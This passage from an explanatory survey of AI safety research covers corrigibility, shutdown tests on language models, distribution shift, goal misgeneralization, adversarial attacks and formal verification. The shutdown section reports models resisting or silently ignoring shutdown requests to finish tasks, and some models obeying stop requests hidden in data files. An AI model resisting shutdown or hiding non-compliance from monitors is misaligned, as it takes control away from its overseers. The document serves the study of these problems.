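Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds on a definition of corrigibility with five parts. The agent shuts down when asked. It doesn't prevent people from pressing the button, and it doesn't cause them to press it. Any agents it creates must also obey shutdown orders. Otherwise, it pursues its task normally. Nayebi argues that no single reward signal can secure all five in every environment, and therefore uses five separate scores, in order of priority:

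1. deference, which is +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights set so that no gain in the lower-weighted scores can make up for a loss of deference. For example, suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10 and the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. Waiting raises the deference part of the sum by 2 × 73 = 146. Acting could raise the truthfulness, reversibility and task parts by at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 in total, so the agent waits. Nayebi proves that an agent which maximises the sum exactly has the required properties in a single round in which it creates no other agents. If the agent learns the scores with small errors, its chance of failure grows in proportion to those errors.

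The drawback of this guarantee is that the agent has to ask for approval before every action. Even then, Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can do harm on average if its overseer approves the wrong things.

The theorem for many rounds is much weaker than the one for a single round. Its conditions on the weights can hold only if the agent values a reward in the next round at less than an eleventh of the same reward now, so it covers only agents that barely plan ahead. Even for an agent that values the later reward at a twelfth, the bound on failures over ten rounds includes a factor of more than five billion. These figures suggest that the scores would have to be estimated far more accurately than usual, although Nayebi describes the remaining work as the ordinary machine learning problem of estimating them accurately.

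A more modest method changes only the training reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, who trained deep RL agents to collect coins on a grid where a button postpones the end of the game. They rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as possible in a game of a given length while having no preference between lengths, and the agents learned this almost perfectly. Ordinary agents tend to press the button to get more coins. The agents trained this way choose the length at random, so they still postpone the end in some games. If a short game allows one coin and a long one allows two, they average 1.5 coins instead of 2. Thorstad objects that this loss can grow without limit as the long game becomes more valuable. Still, the experiment shows that engineers can remove a preference for staying switched on without giving up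 reinforcement learning.

### Telling language models to stop

Thorstad also discusses the best-known shutdown test on language models, by Schlatter and colleagues. They asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems and run a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a message that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

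An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over the current task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Schlatter and colleagues read this as evidence that resistance can arise in leading models and be hard to remove. Thorstad attributes it mostly to unclear instructions, since the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think the shutdown was more than an obstacle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested this explanation by telling three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the models stopped resisting. They also did not resist when told that the shutdown would wipe them and make way for a more capable system. This is hard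 to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation, which such a message should strengthen.

The second reading explains the data better, but it is only partly reassuring, because an operator may not have time to write an unambiguous instruction in an emergency. The wording of the prompt clearly caused the changes in each model's behavior, but it can't explain why Grok 4 reacted so differently from the other two to the same words. That difference must come from how the companies built and trained their models, and the test doesn't show which part of that process was responsible.

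A model also has good reason to hesitate, because a request to stop may come from an attacker. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this by giving models a tool that checks whether a request carries the operator's digital signature. The study inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. With the tool available, models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the kind of work. The study also included smaller tests without the tool, some of which hid the request in a file or database result that the model read during its task. In those tests, the model should carry on. The table gives the results for command-line work.

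| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signature check | Ignored a genuine request, without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

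Without the tool, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also the easiest for an attacker to stop. A test that counted only refusals would rank Gemini 3.1 Pro near the top, even though a line in a data file can usually halt it. Fable 5's rate fell from 23.0% to zero when the surrounding software changed, which suggests that the software matters a lot, although the two sets of tests also differed in size and in whether the request reminded the model of the tool.

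Some refusals had nothing to do with doubts about the sender. In the tests based on real developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the tool had confirmed the signature. Models often gave unfinished work as their reason. When told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In most failures in the other two settings, the model silently carried on with the task, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

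None of these models was learning during the tests, so the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa can't explain what they did. The difference could matter during training, if developers interrupt runs and score them as failures. The shutdown tests don't cover this.

### A switch outside the model

A language model that refuses to stop only produces text. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that this text has an effect only if a program carries it out, so whether anyone can halt the system also depends on what the program is allowed to do and who controls its permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore asks developers to put shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with them.

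In the hospital robot, this could be a relay that cuts power to the motors. It would work the same way whether the robot runs a decision tree, a Q-learner or a transformer. But a robot that learns as Sarsa does might still learn to stay away from the nurse who holds the remote control. An agent that can edit files on the hospital's servers might be able to change the program meant to stop it. Cutting the power also doesn't undo what the robot has already done. The Singapore document therefore makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary, which for a delivery robot might mean finding the medicine it left in the wrong room.

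## Distribution shift: how each kind of model fails on unfamiliar data

A stop button helps only if someone notices that the system is going wrong. Errors are more likely, and harder to foresee, when a model is given data unlike its training data. Its behavior on such data depends partly on its form, as a very small example shows.

### A queue longer than any in the log

A hospital pharmacy wants to predict waiting times from the number of people in the queue. Its log covers queues of 0 to 10 people, and each person adds 3 minutes. One morning 20 people are waiting.

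A decision tree splits the input range into intervals and predicts the average of the training cases in each. If the last interval covers queues of 9 and 10, the tree predicts 28.5 minutes for a queue of 20 or 200.

A ReLU network computes a curve made of straight pieces, and after the last bend it follows a straight line for ever. Suppose training produced

y = 3 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(x − 9)

The second term is a small error that adds only half a minute at x = 10. At x = 20, it adds 5.5 minutes, so the network predicts 65.5 minutes.

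A *Gaussian process* is a Bayesian model that holds a probability distribution over whole curves. Its *kernel* sets how closely the values at two inputs are related. With the most common kernel, the prior correlation between the values at x and x′ is

exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is roughly the distance over which the curve changes. If ℓ is 2, the correlation between 10 and 20 is about 0.000004, so the log has almost no influence on the answer. The model returns to its prior. If the pharmacy gave the prior a mean of 15 minutes and a standard deviation of 10, close to the figures in the log, the prediction for 20 people is 15 minutes, with a 95% range from about −5 to 35.

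| Model | Prediction for 10 people | Prediction for 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| ReLU network | 30.5 | 65.5 |
| Gaussian process | about 30, with a narrow range | 15, with a range from −5 to 35 |

If each extra person still adds 3 minutes, the correct wait is 60 minutes. The network comes closest, and the Gaussian process understates the uncertainty, because 60 is far outside the range it gives. If the pharmacy opens a second counter for long queues, the wait might be 30 minutes, and the tree comes closest. The log doesn't show which will happen. The Gaussian process gives a wider range here than for queue lengths in the log, but the width comes from its prior.

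Which failure is safest depends on the task. A decision tree that controls a painkiller pump can never set a rate above the highest value in its leaves, however unusual the patient. The same limit would be dangerous in a tree that forecasts how much oxygen a ward will need, because the forecast could be too low when demand is unusually high.

These behaviours depend on the exact form of each model, and small changes to that form remove them. For example, a tree with a linear formula in each leaf extrapolates linearly, as does a Gaussian process with a linear kernel.

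A logic program instead fails when its database lacks the facts it needs, though renaming a symbol everywhere does no harm. If the robot moves to a hospital whose database never records `sign_down`, every clause that requires `sign_down(Room)` fails, and the robot never enters a room. If nobody records `occupied`, the condition `not occupied(Room)` always succeeds, because the closed-world assumption treats every room as empty. Standard Prolog stops with an error if a predicate has no definition, but it gives no warning if someone has declared the predicate without giving it any facts or rules.

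### Do Bayesian models know when they don't know?

People often recommend Bayesian methods for unfamiliar data. Many different models fit the training data but disagree elsewhere, and that disagreement should show up as uncertainty. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tested this on neural networks in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. *Covariate shift* means that the inputs change while the right answer for any given input stays the same. The researchers used an unusually accurate method to sample many networks from the posterior, then averaged their predictions. They compared the result with a single network trained the ordinary way, by finding one good set of weights while penalising large ones.

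For one photo classifier, the Bayesian average was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network on normal photos, but it got only 44% of heavily pixelated photos right, compared with the ordinary network's 69%. On handwritten digits with added fog or changed brightness, one version of the Bayesian average did no better than guessing, while a group of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

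The cause is easiest to see in pixels that are black in every training image, such as the corners of the digit images. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, and a black pixel has the value zero, so its weight doesn't affect how well the network fits the training data. The weight's posterior is therefore the same as its prior, and each sampled network has a random weight there. Ordinary training pushes these weights to zero because it penalises large weights.

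Suppose fog raises 100 black pixels to a brightness of 0.1, and the weight on each pixel has a prior standard deviation of 1. Together, these pixels add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1 to the input of a ReLU unit. Averaging over many networks doesn't cancel the noise, because the unit turns negative inputs into 0. A unit whose input would be 0 without the fog outputs about 0.4 on average. The ordinary network's weights on these pixels are zero, so the fog there doesn't affect its output.

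Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any linear relation that always holds in the training data. For example, the percentages of free and occupied beds in a hospital's records might always add up to 100. Training on those records teaches a Bayesian neural network nothing about how to handle a typing error that breaks the relation. In images, random noise breaks many such relations, while rotating or shifting the image mostly preserves them. The Bayesian neural networks performed much better on rotated images than on noisy ones.

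Cruder Bayesian approximations are often more robust, because they stay close to ordinary training. Models that are linear in their parameters, including Gaussian process regression, also mostly avoid the problem, because positive and negative errors cancel in the average. The problem therefore comes from combining a carelessly chosen prior with a nonlinear network. When Izmailov and colleagues gave the first layer a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data don't vary, accuracy under shift improved substantially, though the Bayesian network still did worse than the ordinary one on one type of corruption. Accurate sampling takes so much computation that they could run most of these tests only on small networks.

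Pretrained tabular models offer a more recent test. TabPFN and TabICL are transformers trained on millions of artificial datasets. Given a table of labelled cases, they approximate the Bayesian posterior in one pass. Their training target resembles that of Bengio's Scientist AI, on a much smaller scale. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) points out that in each artificial dataset the labelled cases and the queries come from the same source. The prior therefore leaves out distribution shift, and even a perfect posterior would not account for it.

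One study measured how accuracy changed on 14 datasets where the data shift. On seven, accuracy fell by between 7.4 and 83.5 percentage points. On the other seven, it fell by less than 5 points or rose. The study also compared 16 ways of raising an alarm about a batch of 128 new cases without knowing the right answers. The simplest checks whether the model's confidence has changed. The study's own method briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while staying right on familiar cases. If the model can easily do both, the new batch is probably unfamiliar.

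Averaged over the seven harmful shifts, the simple confidence check and the new method on TabICL each raised the alarm 95% of the time. On the seven harmless shifts, the confidence check gave a false alarm 55% of the time and the new method 43%. On census data where accuracy had risen by 9.4 points, the confidence check raised the alarm every time. The new method's figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used data they knew had shifted to choose one of its settings.

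The model's confidence changes on unfamiliar data, but it is a poor guide to whether the predictions have become worse. Nguyen and colleagues give a reason to expect this problem in any monitor that uses only the inputs. Accuracy falls only if the model receives more cases of the kind it gets wrong, and nobody can identify those cases without some correct answers.

### Trees and networks on shifted tables

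*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, such as predicting hospital readmission for patients admitted by a route absent from the training data. The methods included boosted trees, several kinds of neural network, and training techniques designed for robustness. No method consistently beat ordinary boosted trees. The robustness techniques narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar data, but mainly by doing worse on familiar data.

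The loss of accuracy depended far more on the task than on the method. Boosted trees lost 1.3 points when predicting incomes in a new region and 34.5 when predicting pupils' answers in new schools. On the FICO credit data, where a readable model had matched the black boxes, boosted trees lost 22.6 points when the applicants came from a different risk group. Gardner and colleagues selected only tasks on which well-tuned standard models had a clear gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar data, so these losses are probably larger than usual.

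The losses were largest where the proportions of the outcomes changed most, with a correlation of about 0.7. A change in these proportions is called *label shift*, and it can lower accuracy even if a model is as good as ever at recognising each outcome. For example, a model that is right about 90% of people who repay and 60% of people who default has an accuracy of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84% if 20% of applicants default. If 80% default, its accuracy is 66%.

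Pretrained models have since become the strongest methods on many ordinary tables, but they have not solved this problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on three of the TableShift datasets and found losses of 0.003 to 0.060 in AUC. These look small beside the loss of 22.6 points on the credit data, perhaps because an outcome becoming more common does not by itself lower AUC. The study also compares pretraining on real and artificial data, but that comparison is unreliable because the study counts Google's TabFM among the models trained on real data and elsewhere describes TabFM's training data as artificial.

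Direct comparisons with trees give mixed results. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), XGBoost stayed ahead of an early TabPFN on nine shifted datasets. Its lead was smaller when only the inputs had changed than under *concept shift*, where the right answer for the same input changes. *Beyond IID* (2026), a much larger study, covers 11 models and 142 datasets. Some of its tests hold out whole groups, such as all the patients of one hospital, and others hold out a later period. Pretrained models did best on small tables and on random test cases, while tuned trees and ordinary networks led on held-out groups and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Adjusting for table size removed pretrained models' particular weakness on later periods, but not on new groups.

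Several of the researchers helped create TabPFN or TabICL, so they had no motive to make these models look bad. But they tuned the older models and not the pretrained ones, and the way they prepared the grouped data put one version of TabPFN at a disadvantage. Part of the gap on new groups may therefore come from how the models were tested.

How researchers split the data can also change which family of models looks robust. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) describes an earlier finding that models which look up similar past cases do badly on later data, while plain neural networks hold up. With a different training and validation split, the look-up models improved most, and the ranking moved back towards the usual one.

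Even closely related models, such as the boosted-tree models XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, can fail differently. *TabFSBench* (2025) ranks 24 models as more of their input features shift, for example because sensors fail.

| Model | Rank with no features shifted | 20% shifted | 40% shifted | 100% shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 3 | 13 | 23 | 24 |
| LightGBM | 5 | 10 | 21 | 23 |
| CatBoost | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
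| Plain neural network | 13 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

These ranks are for yes-or-no predictions and don't show how large the differences were. The last column means little, since every feature has been altered. At 40%, CatBoost still ranked fourth while the other two boosted-tree programs were near the bottom, so boosted trees don't all cope badly with broken sensors. The difference must come from details of how each program builds its trees and treats altered values.

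### Accuracy on the line, and the case of CLIP

Across all their tasks and methods, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) had reported a similar pattern for image classifiers, and Loza and colleagues found it again in pretrained tabular models. If the pattern were universal, a buyer could ignore the paradigm and choose the model that does best on familiar data.

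The figure of 0.81 overstates how well that advice would work. Some tasks are easier than others, and models tend to score well on easy tasks both before and after a shift. Pooling the tasks therefore produces a correlation even if, within each task, the models that do better on old data do no better on new data.

There are also clear exceptions. The Bayesian networks above were better on normal photos but much worse on pixelated ones. In 2022, Teney and colleagues found real datasets on which the two accuracies move in opposite directions. This can happen when a model gains accuracy by using a clue that works only in the old setting. For example, a model might recognise which hospital's scanner made an image and base its diagnosis on that hospital's usual rate of disease.

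CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar images than an ordinary network did. In 2021, both classified about 76% of standard ImageNet photos correctly, but on sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP got 60% right and the ordinary network got 25%.

Fang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the variety of its training images. Many people had credited the captions or the training method. To test these explanations separately, the researchers restored the original captions to part of ImageNet and trained a model on it with CLIP's method. The model was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same images.

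Later work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues complicates that conclusion without overturning it. In 2023 they removed the training images that most resembled the test images, and a CLIP model trained on the rest still did well overall, so near-copies were not the main reason for CLIP's performance. In 2024 they trained CLIP models only on natural photos, without drawings or other renditions, and performance on renditions dropped a lot. So sketches were never very unfamiliar to the original CLIP. Distribution shift is always relative to a model's training data, and fewer inputs are unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet.

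### Losing competence and keeping the wrong goal

A classifier that fails on new data gives wrong answers. An agent can fail in two ways, one much more dangerous than the other.

In the simpler kind of failure, the agent's learned behaviour stops working. In the lava world of Leike and colleagues, an agent must cross a bridge over lava to reach a goal. It trains on one map and is tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower. Rainbow averaged −72.5 in the test and A2C averaged −78.5. The two agents had behaved differently with the off switch, but here both were erratic. Sometimes they ran straight at the lava, and sometimes they bumped into the same wall until the game ended, which loses 100 points.

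In the other failure, the agent stays competent but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards them only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. The reward was correct, unlike in reward hacking, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level.

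A success rate can hide an agent's failure to pursue the intended goal. In a later version of the experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, even though it didn't seek the coin out. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often in an agent's path.

To separate the two failures, Langosco and colleagues ask whether a path τ through the game looks more like the work of an agent pursuing some goal or of a fixed device with no goal. A policy counts as misgeneralising its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

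p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

In a small grid, this test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a policy heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. It gave a probability of 7% for a policy that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

It can also be hard to identify the wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no noticeable effect on them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, moving past the spot where the estimates were highest.

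More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Engineers can add this variety only if they think of the ambiguity beforehand. In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, so someone would have to decide that before calling either choice wrong.

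The same ambiguity would affect other paradigms. A decision tree or a logic program trained on those levels could also settle on "go right", as the hospital's program settled on "enter any linen store". Someone reading the tree or program might spot the bad rule before anyone used it. Langosco and colleagues argue that the consequences depend on capability, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one mostly causes accidents.

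Çağatan and Zhao tested language model agents in the lava world too, using the same four models as in the off-switch game. The best possible score in the lava world is about 40.

| Model | Average score in the lava world |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 |

These scores aren't comparable with Rainbow's −72.5, because the games were half as long and the models hadn't practised. All four models are also well behind today's best. Most of the failures came from a lack of competence. GPT-5-mini, for example, recognised the lava and sometimes walked round it, but at other times misjudged which column it was in and stepped up into the lava.

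Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models on the game by reinforcement learning, and models of every size learned to play it well. The same training didn't help in a boat race, because the reward didn't require getting round the track and could be earned by moving back and forth over one arrow. The two larger models collected about 22 points of reward while making almost no progress.

### Inputs designed to fool a model

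The shifts described so far happened by chance or for convenience, whereas an adversary deliberately looks for the worst one. The best-known examples of such attacks are images that a neural network misclassifies after changes too small for a person to notice, but other paradigms are vulnerable too.

A decision tree's output changes abruptly at each threshold. If a tree that sets a pump's rate splits on whether a patient weighs under 55 kg, changing the recorded weight from 55.0 to 54.9 kg can change the rate. In an ensemble, an attacker can push several features just past their thresholds and combine the effects. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that exact verification of such ensembles is hard, and found that boosted trees and random forests were extremely easy to fool on images of handwritten digits. Adding the fooling images to the training data made the boosted trees harder to fool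 without reducing their accuracy.

The hospital's Bayesian network has a similar weakness. The robot waits whenever the pressure mat fires, but if somebody has unplugged the mat and the motion sensor doesn't fire, the network calculates about a 1% chance that the room is occupied, and the robot goes in. The model accounts for random sensor failures but not for someone deliberately disabling a sensor.

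In 2024, Feng and colleagues attacked Bayesian neural networks trained with several leading methods, including accurate sampling, and found them highly vulnerable. They also found errors in earlier experiments that had reported robustness. There had been some hope that Bayesian networks offered a general defence. Izmailov and colleagues cite a proof by Carbone and colleagues that such networks resist attacks that follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input affects the output most, but the proof assumes unlimited data and a very large network.

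The clearest test of whether changing the architecture helps comes from Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it lures KataGo into positions it misjudges, typically ones where a large group of stones forms a ring. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tried three defences. In two they trained KataGo against such attacks, and in the third they replaced its convolutional network with a transformer. Some of the defences stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood a newly trained opponent, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring. Both kinds of network had learned from self-play, in which a program rarely meets an opponent that plays so strangely, so the training games are a more likely source of the weakness than the architecture.

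## Using one paradigm to produce or check another

Replacing KataGo's network with a transformer didn't remove its weakness. Engineers can also combine paradigms, hoping that one will make up for what another lacks. They can mix them inside a single model, as when a neural network reads the hospital's door signs and a logic program decides whether the robot may enter. The network keeps running in the mixed model, so its mistakes can still affect where the robot goes. Or engineers can use one paradigm to produce a separate tree, program or proof that people can inspect by itself. For example, they could use a network to train a decision tree to steer the robot, and the hospital could then run the robot on the tree alone.

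### A network teaches a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for training a decision tree to imitate a deep RL agent. VIPER first trains a tree on the states the agent visits and the actions it takes in them. The tree's mistakes lead it into states the agent never visited, so VIPER runs the tree, adds the states it reaches to the training data along with the actions the agent would have taken there, and trains a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

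A small tree can't copy everything, so VIPER concentrates on the states where a mistake costs most. It samples each state in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

which is the gap between the teacher's value for the state and the value of the worst action there. Suppose that in an empty corridor the robot's best action is worth 10 and its worst is worth 9, while with a patient in the way the values are 10 and −50. The gaps are 1 and 60, so the state with the patient gets 60 times the weight. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an older method without this weighting needed 7,967.

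| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | same action after small input changes, near five states |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 | pole stays up for ten steps |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | none |

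The Pong tree receives the position and speed of the ball and paddle rather than the screen image. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the Atari game, so they couldn't prove that the tree always wins. They could only calculate how far the inputs can change before the tree changes its action, which took under three seconds per state. For a network playing the same game, a verifier available at the time took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

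The tree had played simplified Pong perfectly in 50 test games, but the verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The teacher didn't fail from that position, so the copying had introduced the fault, but nobody could tell whether the teacher had faults of its own. The researchers added one node at the top of the tree, ran the verifier again, and had a proof within five seconds.

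### What happens after ten steps

The cart-pole proof covers only ten steps, and it replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) tried to verify six trees over more steps. All six had nearly perfect average scores; three came from VIPER, and reinforcement learning had trained the other three directly. All six passed the ten-step check, but the verifier couldn't prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. Some of these results may be due to the verifier's approximations or limited memory, but two of the VIPER trees do fail. One of them fails from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly miss the problem.

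VESPA traces each of the verifier's counterexamples back several steps and starts half of the new practice episodes from those earlier states. On cart-pole, the average proved length rose from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 when all practice started from the usual states, but the average score fell from 496 to 423. In a task where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top from every permitted start, compared with 46 of 60 without the counterexamples. Much of the improvement therefore came from repeated training and checking alone.

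These two tasks have only four and two state variables, respectively. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks on a wider range of tasks. Some simple ones solved Pong and half-cheetah, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 input numbers. Only about 400 of the policies were for Atari games, so the failure on Seaquest is weak evidence that no readable policy for it exists. Imitation may also be the wrong way to find one. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) cites evidence that copying a complicated policy can waste a small tree's limited capacity.

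Even when a verifier can check a deep VIPER tree, people can't work through it, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

### When the network stays in charge

An engineer may prefer to keep using the network and treat the tree only as evidence about it. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) did this for teams of simulated drones that send each other messages. Each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes and chose the same action as its network 97.9% of the time. With five drones, the trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including a 1% limit on the probability of a collision, which was 0.3%.

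Farooq and Iqbal also derived a limit on the network's collision probability. It adds the tree's probability to the number of steps, 200, times the rate of disagreement:

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

This limit is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. To prove that the network stays below 1%, the tree would have to match it on more than 99.996% of decisions. Farooq and Iqbal instead simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2%. That is reassuring, but it is a test rather than a proof, and they could have run it without any trees. Even the figure for the trees depends on estimates of how the neighbouring drones behave.

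### Programs that come with a proof

A language model can write an ordinary program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. A proof checker such as Lean then rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the language model or understand its weights. Verifiers can handle a short program written by a language model, even though they can't yet handle a whole language model.

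How often this works depends on the programming language and the set-up. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), language models solved 82.2% of problems in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. Models have improved at the easier task of restoring missing proof hints to a Dafny program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best result on a benchmark for this task rose from about 68% to 89%.

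Proofs have been harder for models to write than programs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that ten frontier models, in the original evaluation on a benchmark published in May 2026, scored 92.18% for writing code from a description and 13.95% for proving given code correct. Agents that revise their proofs using feedback do much better. On VERINA, a set of Lean problems, *Eureka* (2026) lists scores of 10.6% to 19.6% for general-purpose models with 128 attempts per problem, and at least 84.7% for four agent systems that use Lean's feedback. The set-ups differ, and some of the agents' scores count a proof that the specification is wrong as a success.

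The checker's approval also depends on which axioms it allows. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 5 solved 100 tasks under the benchmark's rules. A stricter count, which excluded proofs that relied on disallowed axioms, was 96, or 89 when the model ran at low effort.

### Proving the wrong thing

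Suppose the pharmacists ask for a program to control the painkiller pump, with a proof that no patient under 40 kg gets more than 5 ml an hour. A program that always sets the rate to zero meets this specification but leaves every patient in pain.

Real specifications have gone wrong in subtler ways. AI agents wrote and proved an implementation of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM that packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the scheme's smallest setting but wrong for the larger ones (*The Prover Is the Judge*, 2026). The proofs all passed, and only tests with known answers for the larger settings exposed the mistake. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a problem asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a specification that required only that the numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

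A specification catches a faulty program only if it doesn't contain the same fault. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that when models wrote specifications for incorrect programs, most of the usable specifications rejected those programs. When a specification accepted the faulty program, it was usually because the program had misled the model, as in 81.82% of such cases with GPT-5.5. It is therefore safer to write the specification before the model has seen any code.

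People can also test the specification itself. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) checks whether a specification accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. For the pump, one wrong output would be a rate of zero for a patient in severe pain. This method catches only the mistakes that somebody thought to include.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of assurance from programs to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

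Suppose the hospital wants a guarantee that its robot never hits a person who is standing still. In the world model, the robot detects people 1 metre away, reacts within 0.2 seconds and slows down by 1 metre per second every second. At speed v it needs this many metres to stop:

0.2v + v²/2

At 1 metre per second the robot needs 0.7 metres to stop, so the verifier can approve a controller that never goes faster. But on a freshly mopped floor the brakes might be half as effective, and the robot would need 1.2 metres. It would then hit the patient, even though the proof is correct for the world model.

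The obvious remedy is a more cautious world model. If the model assumes the weaker brakes, the verifier can approve speeds up to about 0.9 metres per second, which is only a small drawback for the hospital. Hazards that nobody thought to include in the model, such as a coat hanging over the sensor, are a harder problem. Engineers know the equations for a cart and pole, but Bastani and colleagues had no such equations even for a video game. Nobody has equations for how patients will react to a robot, let alone how millions of people will react to an AI's advice.

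The specification is easy to write when safety can be defined as a distance between two objects, but much harder when it means "do no harm." Language models have made mistakes even when writing specifications for textbook programming problems.

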